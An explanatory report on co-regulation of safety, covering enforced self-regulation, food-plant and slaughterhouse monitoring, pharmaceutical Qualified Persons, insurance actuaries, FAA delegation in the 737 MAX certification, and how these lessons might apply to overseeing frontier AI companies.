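# Co-regulation of safety: when a regulator can rely on firms' own staff and contractors to do the monitoring

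## What co-regulation is and why regulators use it

Under co-regulation, the state sets or approves the rules for an industry and can punish firms that break them, while the firms, or contractors they hire, do much of the checking. Versions of it exist in aviation, coal mining, food production and drug manufacture. Regulators use it mainly because they have too few inspectors, and because people inside a company tend to know its products and practices better than a visiting official does. The obvious weakness is that a company has a stake in what its own checkers find.

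A company can inspect its own plant far more than the government does, as happened at an American-owned drug factory in Australia around 1980. The company's headquarters sent a team twice a year, normally three people, who arrived unannounced and stayed for over a week. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the employees knew about the visit beforehand. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite reported these figures in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) after visiting the plant. Assuming a five-day working week, the company spent at least thirty inspector-days a year there and the government spent one. This was a single plant, and Braithwaite was describing the more reputable firms, so the ratio is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

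### Between government inspection and self-regulation

Co-regulation falls between direct government inspection and voluntary self-regulation. Under direct inspection, the state writes the rules and its own officials check whether firms obey them. Under voluntary self-regulation, as a Carnegie Endowment book chapter defines it, corporations choose to adopt rules that they design and enforce themselves. The boundaries of co-regulation are not settled. *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019), a literature review for the British government, found that scholars and practitioners use the terms "self-regulation" and "co-regulation" inconsistently. The review borrows a scale from Bartle and Vass that sorts schemes by how much legal backing they have. At the top, the regulator and firms cooperate in running statutory rules. Further down, a public authority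 delegates its legal powers to an industry body, or parliament gives such powers to a self-regulatory scheme. Lower still, the state only encourages a scheme, and at the bottom it plays almost no explicit part.

The OECD's *Regulatory Alternatives* (2002) uses "co-regulation" to mean that an industry writes a code in consultation with government, legislation endorses or refers to the code, and an industry or professional body usually punishes breaches. Many safety regimes leave more to the state, including the power to prosecute. The European Union's media directive, in its *General Provisions for Audiovisual Media Services*, calls for such codes to provide for regular, transparent and independent monitoring and for effective sanctions. A reader therefore cannot tell from the label alone how a scheme works, and has to check which powers the state has kept.

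Official advice has not always favoured co-regulation for dangerous activities. The Australian Law Reform Commission (2012) cited a government handbook's advice that self-regulation may suit low-risk problems with no major public health and safety concerns, and extended the point to co-regulation. Braithwaite, however, took his examples from hazardous industries: coal mines, airlines and drug laboratories. There, the firms' own checks supplemented legal minimum standards, some government inspection and the threat of punishment, so the handbook's caution applies less to them than to cases where a government intends to remove those safeguards.

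### Who can do the checking

Front-line safety monitoring is the routine work of testing and inspecting an activity and recording whether it is safe and complies with the rules. Officials can do it, as the health department's inspector did in the Australian plant. They have legal powers and no stake in the firm's sales, but they visit rarely and have to be generalists.

The firm's employees can also do the monitoring, and an employee whose job is to check safety or compliance is an internal monitor. One example is the pre-shift examiner in American coal mines, a miner who checked the air, the roof supports and the conveyors before anyone else entered a working area. An examiner who found a hazard put up a danger sign, told a mine official and wrote the problem in a book kept at the site. Government inspectors later read the book. Braithwaite found that they cited the mine for recorded violations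 that still existed but not for those it had fixed. This gave the mine a reason to fix the problems its own examiner had recorded.

The third kind of checker is an outside auditor, a person or company, usually paid by the firm, that checks the firm's safety and reports the result. In the Australian state of Victoria, for example, food businesses had to write programmes identifying the points where contamination could arise, and the OECD records that the scheme included independent auditing. Most systems combine all three kinds. Some add an industry association, which is independent of any single member but answers to the members together.

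### The case for delegation

The simplest argument for co-regulation is that it allows more inspections. Braithwaite thought governments could never afford to inspect every workplace, product and set of accounts properly, even with larger budgets. He compared two inspection programmes for American securities dealers. The National Association of Securities Dealers, an industry body, inspected 45 percent of its members in 1968. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, inspected 5.5 percent of non-member dealers in 1969. These figures don't show what the inspectors noticed. They also cover different years and different dealers, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain an eightfold gap.

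Depth is the more interesting argument. Company inspectors in the drug industry were often better trained than officials, many of them with doctorates, and they specialised in their employer's products. They also met less resistance. One American executive told Braithwaite that staff had instructions to answer only the questions a government inspector asked and to volunteer nothing, whereas the company's compliance staff could "ask anyone anything and expect an answer". (A production manager in Guatemala was less warm about the auditors from headquarters and called them "a pain in the ass".)

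Insiders could also check on staff covertly. One quality assurance manager suspected that laboratory staff who measured a drug sample at 80 percent of its proper strength would assume the test was faulty and record 100 percent. The manager occasionally slipped understrength product into the samples to test them, which government inspectors had no legal authority to do. At another company, a medical director suspected that a scientist had run only 10 of 100 required trials and invented the other 90. The director could quietly compare the reported results with the number of animals taken from the store and the amount of drug used. An official's request for the same records might have alarmed the scientist into pouring away enough of the drug to match the reported results.

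Delegation also moves much of the cost of inspection from taxpayers to the firm. Braithwaite thought this was fair as well as cheap, because the price of a product should include the cost of controlling the harm it can do. The OECD adds that industry experts often take part in co-regulation without pay. It also warns that co-regulation requires close contact, which creates a higher than normal risk of capture, in which a regulator or auditor comes to serve the interests of the firms it checks.

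The evidence that company inspectors can see more than officials is detailed and convincing, but the evidence that they usually do is much thinner. Braithwaite's research programme included interviews with more than 200 senior executives in fifty transnational companies, many of whom spoke on a promise of confidentiality. Executives have reasons to speak well of their own compliance departments. Later research has not filled this gap. McEntaggart and colleagues reviewed about 100 sources on self-regulation and co-regulation and found only one study with an experimental design.

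### Able but not always willing

The central difficulty with delegation is that a firm that sees a problem may not act on it. Braithwaite wrote that firms may be more capable than the state of policing their own conduct, but "they are not necessarily more willing to regulate effectively".

Braithwaite explained this in terms of the firm's costs. A voluntary programme will stop many violations that lose the company money, and others that make no difference to its finances. It will even stop some that would be profitable in the short run, because strictness keeps employees careful. One drug company failed a batch that was slightly too strong to show its staff that specifications mattered, although the regulator would probably never have noticed. But Braithwaite expected companies commonly to ignore their own inspectors' recommendations in the cases a regulator cares about most, where a hazard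 is expensive to fix and outsiders are unlikely to discover it.

The history of MER/29, a drug made by the American company Richardson-Merrell, shows that even good monitoring can achieve little on its own. Two competitors tested the drug, found it dangerous and warned Richardson-Merrell. The company ignored them, and they took no further action. Braithwaite thought that a trade association programme for sharing such results, as a supplement to government control, might have averted the disaster.

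Firms also differ in why they break rules. In *The regulatory state and beyond*, a study of Braithwaite's work, Scott repeats the regulation scholars Kagan and Scholz's distinction between firms that want to obey the law, firms that obey only when it benefits them, and firms that lack the competence to obey even if they want to. Delegation is safest with firms that want to obey. Firms that obey only when it benefits them need to face a credible threat. Incompetent firms are poor candidates for delegation. Braithwaite accepted this for small businesses, which he thought could not sustain an independent compliance unit and would still need direct government inspection.

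### Enforced self-regulation, step by step

Braithwaite's answer was a model he called enforced self-regulation. It uses the firm's ability to monitor and tries to supply the missing will by law. As he set it out in 1982, it works like this:

1. The government compels each company to write rules fitted to its own operations.
2. A regulatory agency approves the rules, or returns them for revision if they are too weak. Citizens' groups and other interested parties can comment. No rules may fall below the minimum standards that the legislature has enacted.
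3. The company sets up and pays for an internal compliance group, which looks for violations and recommends discipline for the people responsible.
4. If management overrules the group or leaves a violation uncorrected, the group's director must report this to the agency. A director who fails to do so is criminally liable.
5. Officials audit the group's independence, efficiency and toughness, with particular attention to how many violators the company has disciplined. They also make occasional spot inspections of the company's operations.
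6. The state can prosecute breaches of the approved rules, and it concentrates on companies that subvert their compliance groups.

The approval in step 2 matters because firms tend to write weak standards for themselves. McEntaggart and colleagues cite studies from several countries that found this in food and alcohol marketing.

The scheme depends mostly on step 4, though. Braithwaite wanted officials to see only some of what the compliance group wrote. The US Food and Drug Administration had met objections to fuller access in 1978, when it made drug-testing laboratories set up internal quality assurance units. Companies argued that a unit writing for government readers would stop being frank with management, and the agency agreed not to request the units' findings in routine inspections. Under Braithwaite's proposal, the group's routine reports would stay private as long as management followed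 its advice, but the regulator would be told of any refusal. He expected most executives to give way, since doing so would usually be less damaging than an investigation, a prosecution and bad publicity. He even saw some risk that managers would concede more than the rules intended.

The threat works only if somebody can find out that a director has stayed silent. Braithwaite therefore kept spot inspections, even for large companies with good compliance groups. Without them, a director under pressure from management could stay quiet at little risk.

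No complete scheme of this kind existed when Braithwaite wrote, but he found the parts in use. Airlines wrote operating procedures for particular routes, and aviation authorities approved and enforced them. American coal companies wrote roof-support plans for approval by the Mine Safety and Health Administration. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to sixty days in prison for failing to follow the approved plan. Braithwaite knew of no other executive who had gone to prison for breaking rules that a company had written and the state had ratified.

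There is also some evidence from the coal mines on how much work it takes to approve so many separate rule books. Officials could approve most plans in a couple of person-days, though an innovative one might take up to thirty. About 90 percent of the dust-control plans were questionnaires that the agency supplied and the companies filled in. A standard form takes little time to approve, but it is less tailored than a set of rules written for one mine.

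Scott considers the 1982 article important because it gave businesses a significant part in making regulation work and still left the state a central role in setting norms, monitoring and enforcement. Braithwaite and Ian Ayres later developed the enforcement side into the "enforcement pyramid", in which a regulator starts with advice and moves up to heavier sanctions when advice fails.

### Frontier AI developers

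The same questions now arise for a few companies in the much younger AI industry. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models; several laws set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations. In the United States the term usually means OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, though Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop such models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. A model evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, for example whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack. A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which dangers it tests for and how it will respond to given results.

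Six companies that signed an accord with the White House (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to have an internal safety-monitoring team and an outside auditor in place by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. On their own, the pledges are much closer to voluntary self-regulation than to Braithwaite's model, in which criminal law backs the duty to report an overruling.

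The small number of AI companies also changes the case for delegation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on one developer's policy proposals, observed that with roughly five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch. A health department cannot keep an inspector in every drug factory year-round, but a government could plausibly keep a team at each of five or six AI companies. If it relies on the companies' staff and contractors instead, the reason has to be that they know more or can see more, since hiring enough inspectors would be fairly cheap.

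## Deciding which monitoring tasks to delegate

A regulator rarely has to choose between delegating all the monitoring at a firm and delegating none of it. A slaughterhouse, for example, has to look for diseased carcasses, test for bacteria, keep its cold rooms cold and decide how fast to run the line. The same company may be a reliable monitor for some of these tasks and a poor one for others, so the regulator should decide task by task. Five questions help:

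1. Can someone else measure the result and repeat the measurement? If so, the regulator can recheck a sample of cases and catch false reports. A second person can easily read a cold-room thermometer, but nobody can repeat an inspection of a carcass that has already left the plant.
2. Is there a written standard? Without one, the checker decides what counts as safe as well as whether the firm has achieved it.
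3. How soon does a mistake show? If errors come to light within hours, the regulator can correct a bad checker before the damage accumulates.
4. Can anyone undo the harm? A plant can trim a dirty carcass a second time, but it can't reverse a fatal case of food poisoning.
5. Does the firm itself lose by missing the danger? Food companies do lose customers when their products make people ill, but investigators often cannot trace an illness to one plant, so the plant at fault may pay little or nothing.

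If the regulator can repeat a firm's measurements, this can make up for the firm's weak incentive to report honestly, because the regulator is more likely to catch cheating. Repeat measurements help much less when a mistake does permanent harm and only becomes apparent late, because the regulator may not check until after the damage is done. In those cases, the regulator should do the task itself or complete its own check before the activity goes ahead.

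### Prescribing technology, results or management

The type of rule a regulator can write also affects how much it has to delegate. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three types by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in. A technology-based rule specifies the equipment a firm must use or the steps it must follow. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule requires the firm to study its own hazards and plan how to control them. Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation belongs to this last type.

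The choice depends on what it would cost the government to measure the harm and to work out a good method for preventing it. If the government can cheaply measure the harm, or something closely correlated with it, a performance rule will usually work best because firms can look for the cheapest way to comply. If firms resemble each other and their technology is stable, the government can work out a good method once and require everyone to use it. Management-based regulation is for cases where neither condition holds.

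Food safety is one of these cases. Laboratory tests for bacteria take time, and a plant sometimes has to ship perishable meat before the results arrive. Plants also differ too much for one method to suit them all. American regulators therefore adopted a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), which the Department of Agriculture extended to meat and poultry in 1996. Each plant lists what could go wrong at every stage of production and identifies the points where it can control a hazard. It then sets its own limit for each point, decides how often to check it and what to do when a reading exceeds the limit, and keeps records for government inspectors. The plant doesn't need approval before it starts.

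Regulators can combine the types. The Department of Agriculture originally backed its HACCP rule with performance standards for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, which gave it some evidence of whether the plants' plans worked. A federal appeals court weakened this check in 2001, when it held that the department had no authority to set the *Salmonella* standards because they partly measured contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant.

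A regulator also has to decide whether to require the plan, its implementation or both. Coglianese and Lazer modelled this as a choice the firm makes in two stages. The firm first compares the cost of planning, Cp, with E(M), the payoff it expects from carrying out whatever the planning turns up. Once it has planned, it knows the actual payoff, M. There are four possible cases:

| Is planning worth the cost to the firm? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the regulator must enforce |
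|---|---|---|
| Yes: E(M) > Cp | Yes: M > 0 | Nothing |
| No: E(M) < Cp | Yes: M > 0 | Planning |
| Yes: E(M) > Cp | No: M < 0 | Implementation |
| No: E(M) < Cp | No: M < 0 | Both |

A Massachusetts law requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, but it doesn't require them to follow the plan. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

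Enforcing only implementation can discourage firms from planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover a project worth $1 million to it. The expected payoff is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will make the firm carry out at a cost of $2 million. The expected payoff falls to minus $100,000, so the firm is better off not planning. If it has already planned, it has a reason to hide what it found. Coglianese and Lazer thought the last case in the table, where the regulator has to enforce both stages, was probably the most common. It is also the most demanding, because the regulator must be able to judge both the plan and the work.

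Frontier AI developers seem to fit the conditions for management-based rules, since their methods change quickly and nobody can directly measure the risk of a rare disaster. But there are so few developers that a regulator could review every plan in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration had too many seafood processors and too few staff to do that, while its better-funded Canadian counterpart required processors to get their plans approved.

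### Whether planning rules reduce harm

The best evidence comes from management-based rules for toxic chemicals, which fourteen American states adopted in the 1990s. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those subject to such rules with those that were not. Plants under the rules had larger decreases in the total pounds of toxic chemicals they released and were more likely to cut pollution at its source.

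The comparison between states makes this study much stronger than a before-and-after study, but the plants reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of similar policies, warns that better monitoring by regulators could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether the regulators can verify the reports. It also finds that the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 had a significant effect on toxic releases.

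The early results for food and chemical safety are encouraging but harder to interpret. Coglianese and Lazer reported that *Salmonella* became 10 to 60 percent less common in meat and poultry after HACCP began, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven major foodborne bacteria fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1997, although the first of the two federal planning rules for chemical accidents dates only from 1992. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledged that none of these figures is adjusted for other causes.

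Compliance was poor over the same period. Three years after HACCP reached the seafood industry, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rules. The Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000–01 and found significant violations in 44 of them, including 42 that had not completed their hazard analysis. The sample was less than 1 percent of the plants the department inspected, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the result suggests that many firms had not thought through their hazards as the rule intended.

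### Compliance and adequacy

Those incomplete analyses are a different problem from a worker skipping a temperature check. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal AI law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), separates the two. Compliance assurance means checking whether a firm does what its written safety rules say. Adequacy assurance means judging whether those rules are good enough, which in ARI's proposal means meeting the federal minimum standards. If a plant's plan says that staff will check the cooler every four hours, compliance assurance means finding out whether they did, and adequacy assurance means judging whether four hours is too long and whether the plan leaves out a more serious hazard.

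ARI would let government-accredited private bodies take on compliance work in stages, but it would never delegate judgements of adequacy. It reasons that compliance is a technical finding against a fixed, published standard, while judgements of adequacy influence what the next standards will require and are therefore a matter of public policy. A more practical reason is that a company can follow a weak plan perfectly, and a regulator that checks only compliance will find no fault with it.

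By 2002, the US Department of Agriculture was checking whether meat plants followed their HACCP plans, a task it could have shared, and in practice was leaving the adequacy of those plans to the plants. It had inspectors in every plant, but they lacked the expertise to judge the plans. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

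The case for trusting firms to judge adequacy, like the case for delegation in general, is that insiders know more. Coglianese and Lazer add that insiders also notice sooner when conditions change. ARI accepts that AI developers have the deepest technical expertise, and would give them a say in the standards but not let them write the final version.

A firm's better knowledge of its own hazards seems a good reason to have it draft and defend its safety plan, but not to let it decide whether the plan is good enough. The firm can most easily leave out the hazards that only insiders could find, and it may be tempted to if they are expensive to fix. But the power to approve plans is of little use to a regulator whose staff can't follow the firm's reasoning. Such a regulator has to hire people who can, or borrow experts from elsewhere in the industry, where other firms have a shared reputation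 to protect.

Checking compliance can also require judgment. Massachusetts requires a "good faith and reasonable effort" to identify ways of using fewer toxic chemicals, so the checker has to decide what is reasonable. Regulators can therefore safely delegate compliance checks only where the standard is specific enough for two competent checkers to reach the same answer.

### Carcass sorting in American slaughterhouses

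Federal law requires government inspectors to examine carcasses after slaughter. Inspectors traditionally used sight, touch and smell, which can reveal disease and dirt but not bacteria. In 1997 the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the Department of Agriculture's inspection agency, began a pilot in 20 chicken, five turkey and five hog plants. Plant employees sorted the animals and carcasses, trimmed off contamination and identified diseased parts before the government inspector saw them. The inspector still looked at every carcass, and FSIS shifted effort to checks away from the line, such as those of hygiene and records. It later offered similar systems more widely, to poultry plants in 2014 and to hog plants through its *Modernization of Swine Slaughter Inspection* (2019).

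In its own evaluation of the hog pilot, FSIS concluded in 2014 that the pilot protected the public at least as well as traditional inspection. According to the agency's summary in *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System (NSIS)* (2026), the pilot plants complied better with sanitation and HACCP rules and had equal or better *Salmonella* results. A 2019 risk assessment found that moving inspectors away from the line was unlikely to increase *Salmonella* on carcasses.

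These findings are useful, but they come from a small sample of five pilot plants compared with 21 others. Part of the evidence for equal protection was that the pilot plants received more government checks, but the number of checks measures effort, not safety. FSIS also used the pilot to justify ending the speed limit of 1,106 hogs an hour. But the five plants averaged an estimated 1,099 an hour in 2013, and the fastest ran at 1,295, so the pilot provided little evidence about much higher speeds.

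In Consumer Federation of America's *SFC Comments on Swine Line Speed rule* (2026), consumer groups object that the 2019 rule dropped the *Salmonella* standards for whole hog carcasses and let plants choose their own microbiological tests. FSIS had already stopped its own *Salmonella* sampling of market hogs because a 2010–11 survey found the bacteria on only about 1.66 percent of chilled carcasses, too few in the agency's view to justify the expense. That is a reasonable argument about cost, but letting plants choose what to test for also lets them decide what monitoring is adequate. The consumer groups note that another bacterium, *Yersinia enterocolitica*, occurs almost exclusively in pork and causes almost 117,000 illnesses and 35 deaths a year in the United States.

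The United Food and Commercial Workers Union sued over worker safety, and in March 2021 a federal court in Minnesota struck down the removal of the speed limit. The court held that it was arbitrary and capricious for FSIS to invite comments on worker safety and then fail to consider them. The court did not find that the meat was less safe, and it left the rest of the 2019 rule in force, including the sorting by plant employees.

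FSIS then let six plants run at between 1,206 and 1,450 hogs an hour in a trial that began in 2022. Inspectors recorded a violation rate of 0.73 percent for general sanitation rules in these plants, against 5.86 percent in large traditional ones. But the six needed a clean enforcement record to enter the trial and already had far lower rates before it, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of speed. They did worse than traditional plants on HACCP recordkeeping and on HACCP monitoring and corrective actions. The rates were only 0.15 percent for both, but a regulator that delegates monitoring depends on those records. The plants found *Salmonella* in 1.63 percent of their samples, almost the same as in the government's survey, although that survey was more than a decade old and the plants took the new samples themselves.

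Outside researchers also studied 574 workers in the six plants. Faster lines increased the risk of muscle and joint disorders in one plant and either reduced it or made no difference in the other five. The number of pieces each worker handled per minute mattered more than the speed of the line, so a plant could offset a faster line by adding staff, though it might not do so without outside pressure.

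In February 2026 FSIS again proposed to remove the line-speed limit for hog plants in the new system. Inspectors could still order a slower speed if the plant lost control of its process or they could not examine each carcass properly. The proposal would also end the plants' annual statement that they monitor working conditions, on the ground that worker safety is the responsibility of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. A parallel proposal, described in FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026), would raise the limit for chickens from 140 to 175 a minute. Anderson (2026), in *Comment Letters on the USDA Food Safety and Inspection Service’s proposal*, opposed both changes as harmful to workers. On 4 June FSIS (2026) was still reviewing comments, and the old limits remained in force except at plants with waivers.

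Another change is already final. Under FSIS's *Visual Post-Mortem Inspection in Swine Slaughter Establishments* (2026), published in May, employees who sort hogs in the new system no longer have to cut open lymph nodes in the jaw or feel the internal organs. FSIS argues that less cutting and handling may spread fewer bacteria. According to PolicyRisk's *USDA Tells Pig Inspectors*, the rule took effect on 20 July, and inspectors condemned only about 0.063 percent of hogs (roughly one in 1,600) after slaughter between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a back-check has to cover many carcasses to show whether sorters are missing diseased ones.

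Sorting hog carcasses for visible defects is a good candidate for delegation because there are written standards, and a government inspector can check the same carcass moments later and have the plant correct a mistake. But the plant loses money on each carcass it rejects, so the inspector's check has to remain, and it has to be long enough to be useful. A carcass passes about every 3.3 seconds when the line runs at 1,106 hogs an hour, and about every 2.5 seconds at 1,450.

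The regulator should be more cautious about delegating bacterial testing, because illness appears after the meat is gone and is hard to trace to its source. Plants can take the samples, but the regulator should choose the tests and take some samples of its own. It also has to handle its results competently. FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2025) reported that the agency had to recalculate several months of *Salmonella* ratings after finding errors in them.

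Line speed is the weakest of the three candidates for delegation because the plant gets most of the benefit of a faster line, while workers and consumers bear much of the risk. A plant can reasonably propose a speed, but the regulator should keep the power to set a limit and slow the line.

The table applies the same reasoning to the main tasks in a food plant.

| Decision | Task | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
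| Delegate | Logging temperatures and maintaining cold rooms | Faults show quickly, and spoiled stock costs the firm money |
| Delegate | Searching for hazards and drafting the safety plan | The firm knows its own process best, and the regulator judges the draft |
| Delegate with back-checks | Sorting carcasses for visible disease and dirt | An inspector can repeat the check, but the plant loses money on rejected carcasses |
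| Delegate with back-checks | Taking samples for bacteria | Others can repeat the test, but illness appears late and is hard to trace |
| Delegate with back-checks | Checking that staff follow the plan | The standard is in writing, but the firm controls the records |
| Keep | Choosing the required tests and limits | The choice determines how much risk the public bears |
| Keep | Judging whether the plan is adequate | The firm can leave out hazards that are expensive to fix |
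| Keep | Limiting line speed and punishing violations | The firm gains from speed, while others bear much of the harm |

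## Making internal safety staff independent

Few kinds of monitoring can be rechecked as completely as the sorting of hog carcasses. An engineer who spends months on the safety analysis of an aircraft's controls may be the only person who reads all of it closely. A regulator that relies on such an employee has to know whether they will report a problem even when the report costs their employer money.

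### What the employee needs

An employer can punish a monitor for an unwelcome finding without dismissing them, by withholding a pay rise, assigning duller work or moving them up the list for the next layoffs. Protected tenure and pay mean that the managers who suffer from a finding have no say in the monitor's salary, promotion or dismissal. Complete protection of this kind is rare. More often, the firm must tell the regulator when a monitor leaves, which at least makes a dismissal harder to hide.

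The monitor also needs a reporting line outside production, because a manager whose bonus depends on deliveries is a poor supervisor for someone who can stop them. The line has to reach someone senior enough to settle a dispute in the monitor's favour. Braithwaite considered letting compliance groups tell the board or a committee of outside directors when management overrules them, but he thought this weaker than legally requiring the compliance director to tell the regulator.

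A personal legal duty like that one helps honest employees as well as threatening dishonest ones. It is harder for a manager to argue with an employee who would break the law by signing than with one who only has a different opinion. The duty can backfire if the law also punishes honest mistakes, because the monitor may avoid looking closely or writing down doubts, so it is safer to punish only the failure to report a known problem.

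Monitors need a way to report to the regulator without their employer's permission and without risking a claim for breach of confidence. Someone at the regulator also has to read the reports and act on them.

Belonging to a profession gives an employee something to lose outside the firm. A pharmacist who signs a false record risks losing the right to work as a pharmacist anywhere, which may outweigh the risk of being fired for refusing to sign. This depends on whether the professional body is willing to discipline its members and whether employers need to hire them.

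### The Qualified Person in medicine

Under Directive 2001/83/EC, the European Union's main law on human medicines, a manufacturer cannot sell a batch until an expert called a Qualified Person has certified it. Each manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person permanently available. Candidates need a degree in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or a related science, and usually two years' experience with a licensed manufacturer.

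The Qualified Person checks that the factory made and tested the batch as the law and the product's licence require. This mostly means reviewing other people's work, such as laboratory results, supplier audits and explanations for any departure from normal procedure. The Qualified Person then certifies the batch in a register, which the firm must keep available to inspectors for at least five years.

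The strength of this design is that the firm can't sell anything without the Qualified Person's signature, whereas management can ignore a compliance officer's memo. The directive also requires the firm to give the Qualified Person the facilities to do the job, and to tell the authorities immediately if it replaces that person unexpectedly. Member states must enforce the Qualified Person's duties through administrative measures or a professional code, and may suspend a Qualified Person once disciplinary proceedings begin.

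The protection has gaps. The Qualified Person can be an ordinary employee whose pay the firm controls, and the directive contains no general duty to tell the regulator about pressure from management. A firm with several Qualified Persons might also take a doubtful batch to the one most likely to approve it.

Independence also cannot make up for a bad specification. In 2018 European authorities recalled many blood-pressure medicines containing valsartan after NDMA, a probable carcinogen, was found in the active ingredient from a Chinese supplier. The contamination probably began when the supplier changed its process in 2012. Qualified Persons had certified affected batches for years because the required tests did not look for NDMA. Better job protection would have made no difference, because the failure was in adequacy assurance rather than compliance assurance.

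### The actuary in insurance

A life insurer collects premiums now for payments it may not owe for decades, and an actuary estimates how much money the insurer must hold to make them. Optimistic estimates make the insurer look more profitable, and customers may not discover a shortfall until they retire.

Canada's Insurance Companies Act requires an insurer to appoint an actuary and sets out what the actuary must do about a serious problem:

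1. The actuary reports in writing to the chief executive and the chief financial officer any matter that materially harms the company's finances and needs correcting.
2. The directors get a copy.
3. If the actuary thinks the company is not taking suitable action, the actuary sends the report to the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, the federal regulator, and tells the directors.

An actuary who resigns or loses the post must also give the directors and the Superintendent a written statement of the reasons. A successor has to ask for that statement before accepting the job, so an insurer can't easily replace a difficult actuary with someone who doesn't know why the last one left.

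This is the closest of the three designs to Braithwaite's compliance director, since the regulator hears only about problems management has failed to deal with. But unlike the Qualified Person, the actuary can't stop a sale by refusing to sign, so the design depends on the regulator's response.

The British insurer Equitable Life shows how the lack of one protection can make the others ineffective. Britain also required life insurers to appoint an actuary with statutory duties, and its actuaries belonged to a profession that could expel them. But from 1991 to 1997, the regulators allowed the same person to be Equitable's chief executive and its appointed actuary. This left no separate actuary to tell the regulator if the chief executive ignored actuarial advice. The company had promised some customers guaranteed pension rates without setting aside enough to pay for them, and it closed to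 new business in December 2000. Canadian law forbids one person from holding both jobs unless the Superintendent approves it.

### Company employees who act for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for the design of each American aircraft model. Each finished plane then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which is the last step before delivery. For both certificates, the FAA can rely on the manufacturer's employees through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA).

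A company with this authorisation sets up a unit of employees, called unit members (here, delegates), who examine evidence and make official findings for the FAA. For example, engineers at Boeing might run a test to show that a part meets the rules, and a delegate would then decide whether the test proves it. FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the 2024 report of an expert panel that Congress ordered, explains that delegates doing this work are legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it. The company must give them enough authority and must not assign them conflicting duties.

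Boeing received its authorisation in 2009. Before then, the FAA appointed engineers at Boeing individually and dealt with them directly. Afterwards, Boeing chose the delegates, and its managers ran the unit under FAA-approved procedures. The change let the FAA supervise one organisation instead of hundreds of individuals, but delegates now owed their appointments to their employer.

The table compares the three designs, taking Boeing's as it stood before Congress changed the law in 2020.

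| Protection | EU Qualified Person | Canadian insurance actuary | FAA delegate at Boeing, 2009–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure and pay | Authorities learn of an unexpected replacement, but the firm sets pay | Regulator receives written reasons for a departure, but the firm sets pay | Boeing chose delegates and set their pay |
| Reporting line | Varies by firm | Chief executive, with copies to directors | Boeing managers |
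| Personal duty | Certify every batch | Report serious problems | Make findings for the FAA, independently of Boeing |
| Route to the regulator | No general duty to report pressure | Mandatory if the firm fails to act | Largely through the unit's managers |
| Profession | Code or administrative measures, depending on the country | Professional body can expel members | No licence required, though delegates could lose the appointment |

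### How the 737 MAX software escaped review

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017 as a variant of a plane it had first approved in 1967. It had initially kept most of the certification plans for its own engineers, but by late 2016 it had delegated nearly nine in ten of them to Boeing's unit. The delegated work eventually included the safety assessment of flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

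Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. The software moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. In the original design, it acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, needed signals from two kinds of sensor and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. After Boeing extended it to low speeds in 2016, a single sensor could trigger it, and it could repeatedly move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time.

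Before that change, the FAA had already decided what to examine closely. Boeing had described MCAS as an addition to an existing system, so the agency treated it as minor. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff had noted that calling it a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. They decided to present it outside the company as part of the old system, and a Boeing delegate who was supposed to represent the FAA agreed.

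Boeing's analysis also assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it within a few seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that one of Boeing's test pilots took ten seconds to respond in a test scenario, and the result was rated "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about this.

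Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. In both cases a faulty sensor reading had repeatedly activated MCAS. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the FAA, concluded in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The OIG also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process.

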